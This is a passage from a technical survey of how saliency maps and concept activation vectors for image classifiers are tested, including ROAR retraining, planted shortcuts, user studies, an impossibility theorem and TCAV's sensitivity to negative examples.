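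A user who knows about the shift can apply it to the baseline too. The difference between input and baseline is then unchanged, so integrated gradients returns the original map. The failure therefore comes from choosing a baseline without regard to how the data were prepared. The mistake is easy to catch with photographs, where a stray chequerboard is obvious. Kindermans and colleagues note that it is harder to catch with audio, which people can't check by looking.

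### Removing pixels and retraining

A saliency map can change when the network's weights change, stay the same under a harmless shift in the input, and still highlight unimportant pixels. To test for this, researchers can cover the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. But accuracy may fall just because the covered images are unlike those the network was trained on.

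Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, chosen at random, with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the first network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the altered images being unlike the photographs it was trained on, rather than from lost information.

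RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, ranks the pixels of every training and test image by their saliency scores, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trains a new network on the modified training images each time. The better the ranking, the lower the new network's accuracy should be. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each percentage, so testing one saliency rule on one data set took 25 training runs.

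The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels at random, at every level of removal, on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. They also did no better than an edge filter. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants did far better than random. One squares the scores from each noisy copy before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the scores.

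The poor result is partly due to the signs of the scores. The ranking put pixels with strongly negative scores at the bottom, as if they were the least important. After Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, the three basic rules did slightly better than random. The "worse than random" result therefore applies to signed rankings. A fairer summary is that a single gradient map ranks pixels little better than chance under this test.

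Retraining can also give a faithful map a bad score. Suppose that a zebra's stripes and its mane are each enough to identify it, and that the original network uses only the stripes. A faithful map marks the stripes. When they are removed, the new network learns to use the mane and stays accurate, so the map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network is not the one being explained and that redundant features can hide an effect. To address this, they measure accuracy at several levels of removal and look for a sharp drop when the last redundant feature disappears.

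Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, revised for a workshop in 2026, found that a saliency map can score better without containing more information about the network. They applied a Gaussian blur to finished maps, which can't add such information because the blur uses only the map. Across three data sets and nine kinds of map, blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It improved the average score in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant designed to reduce the side effects of removal.

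The cause seems to be the shape of the holes. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, a retrained network still reached 71% accuracy, compared with 28% when they removed half as one random rectangle. Both kinds of hole were chosen without using a network, but a retrained network can fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels and can't fill in a missing head.

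They also give an example with two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, where the label is the value of the first. A map that shows which pixel a given model relies on will sometimes mark the second, and removing that pixel leaves the label fully predictable from the first. A fixed mask that always removes the first pixel makes the label unpredictable, so it scores better even though it contains no information about any model.

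This is relevant to the two methods that did best in 2018, the squared and variance versions, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that they tended to remove whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10's small photographs. Removing the top 70% of pixels according to integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not reduce accuracy, while Grad-CAM's smooth maps did well, and smoothing one of the paper's own maps raised it to Grad-CAM's level. The squared version has some support from *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), where it beat plain integrated gradients in a different set of tests on a model with a known shortcut. It is still unsettled how much of the squared version's lead under ROAR comes from the shape of its masks.

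Most practitioners can't train a model 25 times, so they will cover pixels without retraining. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that the resulting scores depend on the size of the pieces removed, what replaces them, and whether the predicted class or the true one is tracked. A map should at least beat random blocks about the size of its own bright patches, because a blurry map can beat random pixels too easily.

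### Planting a shortcut

A tester can also build a network for which they know what the map should highlight. They add a mark that gives away the label to the training images, train the network on them, and check whether the maps highlight the mark.

A network that can already recognise the disease in an X-ray may ignore an added watermark, even if the watermark predicts the disease perfectly. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) therefore reassigns some of the labels, which weakens their connection to the original image. A network can then reach high accuracy only by using the watermark.

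In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested directly whether a network relied on a spurious signal. They planted one of three signals (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. For example, the tag appeared only on hand X-rays of children before puberty. The researchers then added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant on the signal if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with it, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

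The study compared four saliency rules: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The maps could reveal the model's reliance on the tag or the stripes if the image contained them and the viewer knew to look for them. The maps were less effective for the blur, which has no outline to highlight.

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may only have images without it, so the maps can't highlight it. On such images, maps from networks that relied on the tag were too similar to maps from normal networks to be a conclusive warning. The maps also sometimes made a network appear to depend on a planted signal when it didn't. So a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it until someone removes the tag and runs the network again.

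*Feature salience* (2026) also studies false alarms, using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. One training set had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second had it on half of each, and a third had none. The watermark therefore helps to predict the label only in the first set. The paper concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is about the task. A map that highlights an uninformative watermark can still be right about the network. If a watermark brightens the fur beneath it, the network may have to detect the watermark in order to discount it, and a faithful map would then give the watermark a score even though it doesn't help to predict the label.

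### Giving the maps to people

A map might contain the right information and still be no use to the person viewing it. The most direct test would be to show people some images with their maps and ask them to predict the network's answers to new images, while a control group does the same without the maps. In many user studies, people do a more practical task, such as deciding whether a network is fit for use.

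*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) shows that saliency maps can score well on a numerical comparison without leading people to agree that a model is faulty. The researchers trained a network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest, so that the background alone was enough to tell the classes apart. The maps' similarity to a mask of the regions they were expected to highlight ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. People who saw the maps rated whether the network was fit to recommend, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They gave a sound network adequate ratings, but their ratings of the faulty one varied widely.

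Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar study in 2022 with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. No kind of explanation enabled the unwarned group to detect the faulty networks. Concept scores helped the warned group with the signals that people could see, but SmoothGrad maps didn't help. In the numerical test, saliency maps could expose a visible signal to someone who knew about it. The warned group knew about the possible shortcuts and still didn't benefit from the maps, which suggests that some of the failure lies in how people read them.

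Other studies have found similar results. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which saliency maps helped users no more than the most similar training images did. In the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, people read saliency maps correctly 52% of the time. Saliency maps may still help trained specialists with a narrow task, such as finding lesions on a retina. But given these results, a good score on a faithfulness test is no reason to assume that users will make better decisions.

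### An impossibility theorem

The experiments don't rule out that a better-designed rule would solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no rule in one popular family would.

Their theorem covers rules that are both complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients satisfies both conditions. So does SHAP, a widely used method that averages each input's effect over the different ways of adding inputs to a baseline.

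The theorem also assumes that the network could be any member of a fairly rich class, which must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and differently further away. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. Finally, the baseline has to lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

Suppose that she wants to know whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the logit. She may use any procedure she likes to turn the pixel's score into an answer. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

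specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance, over all the networks where brightening lowers the logit, that she says so, and specificity is the worst-case chance of a correct answer over those where it raises the logit. If she is sure to catch at least 90% of the first kind, then for some networks of the second kind she will be right at most 10% of the time. A biased coin does as well.

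Three networks with a single pixel show why. Let the pixel's value be 1 and the baseline 0:

- Network A outputs *x* everywhere. It rises through the input, from 0 at the baseline to 1.
- Network B climbs from 0 at the baseline to 1.5 at *x* = 0.5 and then falls to 1 at the input.
- Network C falls from 1 at the baseline to 0.5 at *x* = 0.5 and then rises to 1 at the input.

With one pixel, completeness requires the pixel's score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Networks A and B both score 1, though near the input the output of one is rising and the other's is falling. A and C are identical near the input, yet A scores 1 and C scores 0. The score depends on the network's output at the baseline, which can be anything. The same problem arises with many pixels, because the class includes networks that respond to only one of them, and linearity then reduces the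 problem to the one-pixel case.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined a specific family of functions and a set of trained networks. For the simple family *f*(*x*) = *a* × *x*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn at random, they proved that under certain baselines the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained networks on five tabular and three image data sets, changed single features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the scores had predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which the theorem doesn't cover, also performed close to chance on the images.

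The image experiments tested individual pixels, ten at a time. People look at regions of a map, and a region may be informative even when its individual pixels aren't. But the theorem extends to groups of features, so the worst case still applies to regions.

The scores still add up to the difference in output, which is all that completeness guarantees, and in a linear model they still show how each input affects the output. For a small enough change to the input, the plain gradient correctly predicts the change in output, by the definition of a derivative. A user can also change the pixels and run the network. For a watermark of ten pixels and a network whose output can't change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That guarantee covers the worst case, but a practitioner who suspects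 a particular watermark can learn a good deal by erasing it from a few hundred images.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a saliency rule passes all five tests on a zebra classifier, and its map for a new photograph highlights the animal's flank. The user can say that the highlighting depends on what the network learned, not just on the photograph's edges or how its pixels were stored. She can also say that regions highlighted like this one usually carry information about the class, and that people reading such maps have caught the kind of shortcut she planted.

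She can't yet say that darkening the flank would lower the zebra logit, or that the network is responding to stripes there. She also can't rule out a shortcut that nobody thought to plant. The tests measure how well a rule does over many images, and it may still fail on this one. To find out, she would need to edit the flank and run the network again.

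## Building a concept activation vector and scoring a class with it

TCAV, introduced earlier as a way to test for stripes directly, has some steps that depend on what the user knows about the concept and others that are pure calculation.

### From pictures to a direction

The user starts with two sets of images. The positive set shows the concept, for example striped objects of many kinds, and the negative set is usually a random selection of photographs. The images can be new to the network, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its classes. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept in an experiment they describe as using few, although their software's page suggests that "a couple of examples" are enough to learn a concept.

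This step depends on what the user knows. The concept has to be identifiable in the everyday sense, and the user has to find examples of it that differ in most other ways. If all the striped pictures showed fabric, nothing in them would separate stripes from cloth. The negatives have to be chosen carefully too, because random photographs sometimes include striped shirts and differ from the positives in more than stripes. Mucsányi and colleagues consider collecting examples a drawback of the method, since each new concept may need its own set.

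She then chooses a layer. Simple features tend to appear in earlier layers than abstract ones, so she can choose based on roughly how complicated she thinks the concept is. She can also try several layers and compare how well a classifier recognises the concept in each. When Kim and colleagues did this, accuracy was high throughout the network for colours, but rose in the later layers for objects and people.

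The software runs both sets of pictures through the network and records the activation *a* of the chosen layer for each. It trains a linear classifier on these activations, which gives every number in the layer a weight and predicts that the concept is present if

*w* · *a* + *b* > 0

where *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding the products. The boundary between the two predictions is the set of activations where the sum is exactly zero. Moving along the boundary leaves the sum at zero, so *w* is perpendicular to it and points towards the side with the concept. Scaled to length one, *w* is the CAV.

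The classifier's accuracy has to be measured on pictures it wasn't trained on, because it can sort its training pictures perfectly without having learned anything about stripes. Layer 4d of GoogLeNet represents each picture with 103,488 numbers, and with only 60 pictures, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups, even random ones. Kim and colleagues set aside a test set a third the size of the training set.

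They also checked CAVs by eye. One check sorts new pictures by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV, which is highest when the two point the same way. When they sorted striped pictures with a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, and a CAV for "model women" ranked neckties worn by women first. In the other check, they changed the pixels of a random image to match the CAV as closely as possible, which produced recognisable knitted textures and dogs. Both checks rely on a person who knows what the concept looks like. They are useful because they can show what the classifier learned from its examples, which for the pictures of chief executives evidently included something about suits.

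### From a direction to a score

The next step measures how the class logit responds when the activation moves along the CAV. If *h* is the part of the network that computes the zebra logit from the layer's activation, and *v* is the CAV, the sensitivity for a photograph *x* is the directional derivative

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

where ∇*h* is the gradient of the logit with respect to the layer. The software computes it for every photograph in a set of zebras and reports the share with a positive result:

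TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

This step also requires people to choose the class and label the photographs that belong to it. Calculating the derivative and the count requires no further knowledge of stripes.

In a layer with only two numbers, for example, the striped pictures might have an average activation of (3, 1) and the random ones (1, 1). If both groups scatter equally in every direction, the best boundary is perpendicular to the line between the averages. Subtracting the random average from the striped one gives (2, 0), and scaling that to length 1 gives the CAV, (1, 0).

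If a different set of random pictures has an average of (1, 0), the difference becomes (2, 1), and we divide it by its length, about 2.24, to get the new CAV. The table shows the sensitivities of four zebra photographs to each CAV.

| Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity along (1, 0) | Sensitivity along (2, 1), scaled |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1.2) | 0.5 | −0.09 |
| (0.2, −0.6) | 0.2 | −0.09 |
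| (−0.1, 2) | −0.1 | 0.80 |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| **TCAV score** | **0.75** | **0.5** |

The score fell although the network, the zebras and the striped pictures stayed the same. Grass could explain this. If the first negative set contained as much grass as the striped pictures and the second contained less, the second CAV would point partly towards grass. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) call the choice of negatives "rather arbitrary" and show that an adversary could manipulate the scores by manipulating the CAV.

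The score also ignores magnitude. The third photograph's sensitivity along (1, 0) could be −100 instead of −0.1, and the score would still be 0.75. Similarly, a score of 1 can come from a concept that barely moves the logit. In the table, the average sensitivity is about 0.25 for both CAVs, so a user comparing averages would have seen almost no change. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could account for magnitude, but they chose the count because it is easy to interpret across a whole class.

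Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for an explanation software library, reports both scores and magnitudes. It uses 120 striped pictures, 120 random photographs per negative set, 50 zebras and three neighbouring layers of GoogLeNet. With each of two negative sets, stripes scored either 1 or 0.98 at every layer. At layer 4d the score was 1 both times, but the magnitude was 2.20 with one set and 1.08 with the other. Magnitudes are comparable only between CAVs of the same length. Unlike the original definition, the tutorial averages the gradient over five steps from a baseline, as integrated gradients does.

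Like any directional derivative, each sensitivity holds only for a very small step. The step changes the activation directly, without changing any pixels, and there may be no photograph that produces the shifted activation.

### Repeating the test with new negatives

Two sets of random photographs also give a CAV, and that CAV also gives a score. To guard against such meaningless results, Kim and colleagues keep the positive pictures, draw a new random negative set, train a new CAV, and repeat this, typically for 500 runs. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5:

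*t* = (average score − 0.5) / (*s* / √*n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of runs. They also apply a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, which halves the threshold for significance, so that 0.05 becomes 0.025. They report only CAVs that pass.

The comparison with 0.5 makes sense because reversing a CAV turns a score of 0.75 into 0.25, as long as no sensitivity is exactly zero. Random directions that are equally likely to point either way therefore average 0.5. A single random direction may still score 0 or 1, especially near the output. After GoogLeNet's last averaging step, the calculation is linear, so the gradient of the zebra logit is the same for every photograph. Any direction there scores 0 or 1, whatever pictures it came from. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) saw a related measure become more extreme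 towards the output and gave the same explanation.

A small effect can pass the test. If 500 runs have an average score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, *t* is about 4.5, which is highly significant, even though on average only 52% of the zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity. The runs also share the same positive pictures. If these all showed fabric, all 500 CAVs could point partly towards fabric, and the scores would agree with one another.

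Pfau and colleagues tested pairs that they expected to be unrelated, such as textures and great white sharks, or colours and aprons, and found a significant effect at every layer they examined. They attribute this partly to the t-test, which underestimates how much the scores of meaningless CAVs vary, and recommend comparing each score with those obtained from shuffled concept labels instead. The network may use texture to recognise sharks, but a test that finds every concept significant doesn't help the user choose between them.

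The Captum tutorial compares the scores for stripes with the scores for the random sets rather than with 0.5. A classifier with two groups has only one boundary, so the CAV for the random set is the striped CAV reversed. When stripes score 0.98, the random set scores 0.02. The comparison therefore still tests whether the score for stripes differs from 0.5, but it treats the mirrored scores as an independent sample, which makes *t* about 1.4 times as large. The tutorial also uses only four negative sets. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* recommends many random examples and several independent runs, because both CAVs and scores vary with the negative examples.

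### Comparing related concepts

CAVs for similar concepts often point in similar directions. Suppose the average activation is (3, 2) for striped pictures, (1, 2) for dotted ones and (1, 0) for random ones. Subtracting the random average gives the direction (2, 2) for stripes and (0, 2) for dots. Both directions have a 2 in the second coordinate, which might respond to any pattern.

A relative CAV removes this shared part by using the related concept as the negative set. Comparing stripes with dots gives (2, 0), where only the first number remains. With more than two concepts, Kim and colleagues pool the others, so the negatives for stripes are the dotted and meshed pictures. Many of their published results, including those for zebras, use relative CAVs.

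A relative score measures whether stripes matter more than the listed alternatives, rather than whether they matter. With two concepts, one score is again one minus the other. A score of 0.1 for dots compared with stripes doesn't mean that adding dots to a plain picture would lower the zebra logit. The user also has to know which alternatives are worth comparing. Stripes would score high if the only alternative was a texture that no zebra has, and she would learn little from that score about a cue she left out, such as the shape of the mane.

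### Using the difference of the averages

The two-number example found the CAV by subtracting one average from the other. This is also a method in its own right, and it gives a different answer from the classifier when the activations scatter unevenly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives the relation for a classifier that uses least squares:

*w* ∝ Σ⁻¹ (*μ*₊ − *μ*₋)

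Here *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the two average activations, Σ is the table of variances and covariances, and ∝ means "equal up to scale". If the scatter is the same in every direction, Σ has no effect and the two methods agree.

Suppose the averages are again (3, 1) and (1, 1), but within each group the two numbers each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5. The difference of the averages still gives (1, 0) and a score of 0.75, while the classifier gives (2, 1) and a score of 0.5. The striped and random pictures have the same average in the second number, but the classifier uses it because a high value there often goes with a low value in the first, so adding some of it cancels part of the scatter. The averages are about 2.3 standard deviations apart along (2, 1), compared with 2 along (1, 0).

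In *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues argue that TCAV needs the first kind of direction, because the question is how the logit changes when the concept changes. They inserted concepts such as a timestamp into images and compared each image's activations with and without the concept. The difference of the averages aligned better with the change in activations than the classifier's CAV did, at every convolutional layer of one network and on three data sets. This result is partly built in, because the average change over many images is itself a difference of averages. But the comparison seems fair, because the change is what the user wants to know about.

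Pahde and colleagues also made pictures of artificial birds in which a single part, such as the wings or the beak, determined the class. Any network that classified these birds correctly had to use that part, so a good score should be far from 0.5. For two of the three networks, the difference of the averages gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the classifiers' scores were closer to 0.5. For the third network, every method did equally well. They still consider a classifier the better choice for detecting whether a concept is present in a picture.

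Martin's Cambridge master's thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019), compared ways of computing CAVs and found that the difference of the averages was best at reducing the variation in scores and withstanding small changes to the examples. *FastCAV* (2025) proposes a faster replacement for the usual classifier, using the vector from the average of all the pictures to the average of the concept pictures, and reports that both methods give similar insights. Schnoor and colleagues proved that the FastCAV vector is a scaled-down version of the difference of the averages, so the two give the same TCAV score. Some classifiers also approach the same direction when a strong penalty keeps their weights small and the two sets of examples are equal in size.

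None of these calculations reduces what the user has to know, because each average is an average over pictures that she chose.

### Zebras, dumbbells and retinas

Kim and colleagues ran the full procedure on GoogLeNet and Inception v3, using concept pictures from existing collections and an image search engine. For zebras, stripes were consistently the most important of the textures they compared, counting only CAVs that passed the significance test. "Dotted" had a high score at one of GoogLeNet's middle layers, but its CAVs there failed the test. Textures were already influential in earlier layers, whereas for the class "ping-pong ball", concepts of race became more influential towards the output.

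For the class "dumbbell", the researchers collected 30 pictures of each concept and found that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. Other researchers had earlier generated a picture of a dumbbell from a network and found an arm attached to it. The score supported that observation with evidence from the whole class instead of one image. But the researchers who computed the score found arms because they already had a reason to look for them.

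Interpreting a score may take knowledge that is in neither the pictures nor the network. For fire engines, both red and green came out as important. Mucsányi and colleagues read this as a geographical bias in the training photographs, towards countries with red and green fire engines. That reading is sensible, but the score shows only that the fire-engine logit rises in the green direction.

The concepts for testing the retina network came from the signs that doctors use for the diagnosis, including microaneurysms and scars from laser treatment. Collecting examples of these signs required someone with the specialist knowledge to recognise them.

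At grade 4, the scores agreed with the doctors' criteria. At grade 1, microaneurysms correctly scored high, but so did HMA, the aneurysm concept mentioned earlier, which is more common at grade 2. Kim and colleagues linked this to the network's tendency to misclassify grade 1 eyes as grade 2, and suggested that such scores could help experts correct a model.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A high score for HMA at grade 1 means that a small step towards HMA raises the grade 1 logit, which by itself would push the network towards the correct grade. To cause the error, the same step would have to raise the grade 2 logit by more, and a score for a single class can't show whether it does. Testing the difference between the two logits would check this directly. Kim and colleagues don't report trying to give HMA less weight, as the doctor had wished, so it is unknown whether this would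 have reduced the errors.

### The caption experiment

In most of these cases, nobody knew independently what the network had learned. The caption experiment provided an approximate answer. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, using a different amount of caption noise for each network. Without noise, every photograph of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At 30% noise, each photograph had a 30% chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", instead.

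The researchers measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions as the reference answer, because accuracy should stay high only if the network relied on the object. They built image CAVs from ordinary photographs of each class, and caption CAVs from images in which they kept the caption and randomly shuffled all the other pixels, so that only the word was recognisable. For cabs, accuracy without captions indicated that all four networks relied more on the image than the caption, and the image concept had the higher score. For cucumbers, the networks trained with noisier captions were more accurate without captions, and the score for the image concept also rose with the noise.

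The researchers then asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, to answer the same question from saliency maps. They used the networks with 0% and 100% noise and two kinds of map, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each person saw maps from only one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of class and kind of map. In each task, they looked at four photographs and the maps for them, then rated the importance of the image and of the caption from 1 to 10 and their confidence from 1 to 5.

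As reported earlier, people answered correctly 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong concept. For cabs at 0% noise, for example, they rated the caption as more important. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right answer, the other didn't. People were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones, so their confidence didn't indicate whether they were correct.

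This is good evidence that these maps failed to show ordinary viewers which of two visible features mattered. It is weaker evidence that TCAV explains networks to people better, because none of the 50 saw a TCAV score, and the researchers compared the scores with the accuracy themselves. The scores also summarised a whole class, while each judgement about the maps rested on four pictures. In the study of 200 people described earlier, participants did see concept scores, but the scores helped only those warned about possible shortcuts.

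The reference answer is approximate too. Accuracy without captions measures what a network can do when the caption is missing, which may differ from what it does when the caption is there. A network that recognised both cucumbers and the word "cucumber" could rely on the word whenever it appeared and still do well without it. Removing the captions also gives the networks a kind of picture absent from their training data, so some of the loss in accuracy may come from unfamiliarity.

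The researchers had written the captions themselves, so they knew that a caption CAV was worth building and how to isolate examples for it. The people who looked at the saliency maps also knew which two concepts to consider, because the questions named the image and the caption. Someone who had never noticed the captions would not have collected examples of them, so TCAV would not have given her a caption score.

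## Testing whether a concept vector means what its label says

Users name a CAV after the pictures they compute it from, but the calculation doesn't check whether the name fits. If a user collects striped pictures and calls the resulting vector "stripes", she can check whether a different set of random pictures would give nearly the same vector, whether the vector responds to anything besides stripes, whether the answer depends on the layer, and whether the network relies on stripes at all.

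### Would other random pictures give the same vector?

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau measured how much a CAV varies with the choice of random negatives. They drew the negatives many times and added up the variances of the vector's entries.

When a CAV is computed as a difference of averages and the concept pictures stay the same, only the average over the random pictures varies. Its variance is the variance for one picture divided by *N*, the number of independent random pictures. If one entry of the activation has a variance of 4 across random photographs, its average has a variance of 0.04 over 100 photographs and 0.02 over 200. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that CAVs from logistic regression, a common type of linear classifier, follow the same 1/*N* rule under mild assumptions. Their experiments on photographs, tables, text and combined image-text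 models were consistent with this rule.

The TCAV score doesn't follow this rule. In many of the settings tested, its variance fell at first and then levelled off, because the score depends only on the sign of each photograph's sensitivity. Suppose a zebra photograph's true sensitivity to stripes is zero. With 100 random pictures, the measured sensitivity might typically be off by 0.1, and with 10,000 by only 0.01, but it comes out positive half the time in both cases. All the photographs share one CAV, so many of these near-zero sensitivities can change sign together.

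Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using one large negative set and the difference of the averages when the vector's direction needs to be stable. For a stable score, they recommend dividing the random pictures into several smaller sets and averaging the scores, because the variance of that average is inversely proportional to the number of sets.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) object that dividing the pictures makes each CAV noisier. Suppose a photograph's true sensitivity is positive and twice as large as the sampling error of a CAV built from all the pictures. The sensitivity measured with that CAV is positive 98% of the time. If the pictures are divided into four sets, the sampling error doubles, and the sensitivity measured with each CAV is positive only 84% of the time. The averaged score is steadier but closer to 0.5 than it should be.

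They keep a single CAV and replace the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

vote(*x*) = Φ( *κ* × *S*(*x*) / *τ*(*x*) )

Here *S*(*x*) is the sensitivity, *τ*(*x*) is its standard deviation across redraws of the example pictures, and *κ* sets how sharply the vote rises. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. With *κ* = 1, a sensitivity of half the sampling error gives a vote of 0.69, and a sensitivity of three times the error gives 0.999. The original score would count both as 1. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the user has no prior expectation, this vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A smaller value of *κ*, 1/√(*s* − 1), gives a vote with the same expected value as the average of *s* separate runs and no more variance than that average.

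A neutral concept's score remains unstable under the gradual vote. For a photograph with a true sensitivity of zero, the original vote has a variance of 0.25 according to the formulas. Averaging five runs reduces this to 0.05, and the matching gradual vote reduces it to 0.03. The version with *κ* = 1 has a variance of 0.08, which is higher than with five averaged runs. Adding pictures doesn't reduce any of these variances.

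Schnoor and colleagues tested their scores on photographs of ten bird species, with ten attributes as concepts. The version designed to match five runs had a lower variance than the five runs, but the ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so a user who only wants a ranking gains little. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV for the attribute may point partly towards those species. The researchers therefore built a second direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species, and the two directions could give considerably different scores. Adding pictures doesn't remove this difference and only makes the user more certain of a direction that mixes the attribute with the species.

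### Red triangles

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this mixing entanglement. They studied it with Elements, a set of artificial images in which they know how every concept relates to every class. Each image contains several shapes, and they control properties such as colour, size, texture and position. One class consists of images with a striped triangle. A network that recognises this class accurately must be using both properties correctly, because the stripes and the triangle have to belong to the same shape.

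The researchers trained networks on three versions of the collection:

- In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely.
- In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles also came in other colours.
- In the third, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle.

The cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs was not positive in the first version, slightly positive in the second, and almost as high in the third as between two CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for different colours often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the "red" CAV also stood for "not blue" and "not green".

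The overlap changed the TCAV scores for striped triangles. In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high at several layers. In the second, "red" did too. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the network misclassified none of them. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the network probably doesn't use red, and that "red" scored high because its CAV overlaps with the one for "triangle".

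The perfect record shows that the network doesn't need red, since it also recognised striped triangles of other colours. Red could still add a little to the logit, because this would cause few mistakes in a collection where everything red is a triangle. Recolouring a striped triangle and comparing the logits would show whether it does. Either way, a user who took the score to mean that the network needs red would be wrong.

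A user who knows which concepts should be related can find many such overlaps in a table of similarities between all the CAVs. "Blue" and "sky" should be similar, for example. If the CAVs of two unrelated concepts are similar, she can choose examples that differ in only one of the concepts. In the second version of Elements, she could compare red triangles with triangles of other colours. The third version has no triangles of other colours, so she would have to make a blue one herself, and the network was not trained on any.

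### Signs of melanoma

The choice of example pictures (the probe set) matters with real photographs too. Wenkmann and Garreau cite Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity if they come from different probe sets. Ramaswamy and colleagues also list learnability, how easily a concept can be learned from examples, among the factors people overlook. An adversary can also manipulate a concept score. Soni and colleagues make small adversarial changes to the concept pictures while calculating the vector, to make it more stable.

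Nicolson and colleagues show how much the negatives can matter, using a network they trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Given one melanoma and one other lesion, the network ranked the melanoma higher about 91% of the time. Experts had already labelled 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks, in another collection of pictures. The researchers also labelled three possible shortcuts (dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture) and used 70 pictures per concept.

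| Concepts | Negative pictures | Accuracy of the CAV classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical signs | Random | 50–65% |
| Clinical signs | Labelled "absent" by experts | 60–75% |
| Possible shortcuts | Random | 80–90% |

Guessing would give 50%, so some of the classifiers with random negatives had learned nothing about their concept. Part of the reason may be that a ruler is much easier to recognise than an irregular streak. It may also be that the network doesn't represent each clinical sign along a single direction, or that 70 pictures are too few to find that direction.

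The "absent" negatives raised the accuracy, but concepts with opposite meanings often came out as the most similar pairs. "Regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures", and zero or negative similarity with everything else. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negatives are responsible, and a simple example shows how they could produce this effect. Suppose the average activation is (2, 1) for regular vessels, (2, −1) for irregular ones and (0, 0) for pictures with no visible vessels. Subtracting the "absent" average gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), which share a large component for the presence of vessels. Using the irregular pictures as negatives for the regular ones gives (0, 2), which removes that component. This is the relative CAV of Kim and colleagues, and it is closer to measuring what the doctor wants to know.

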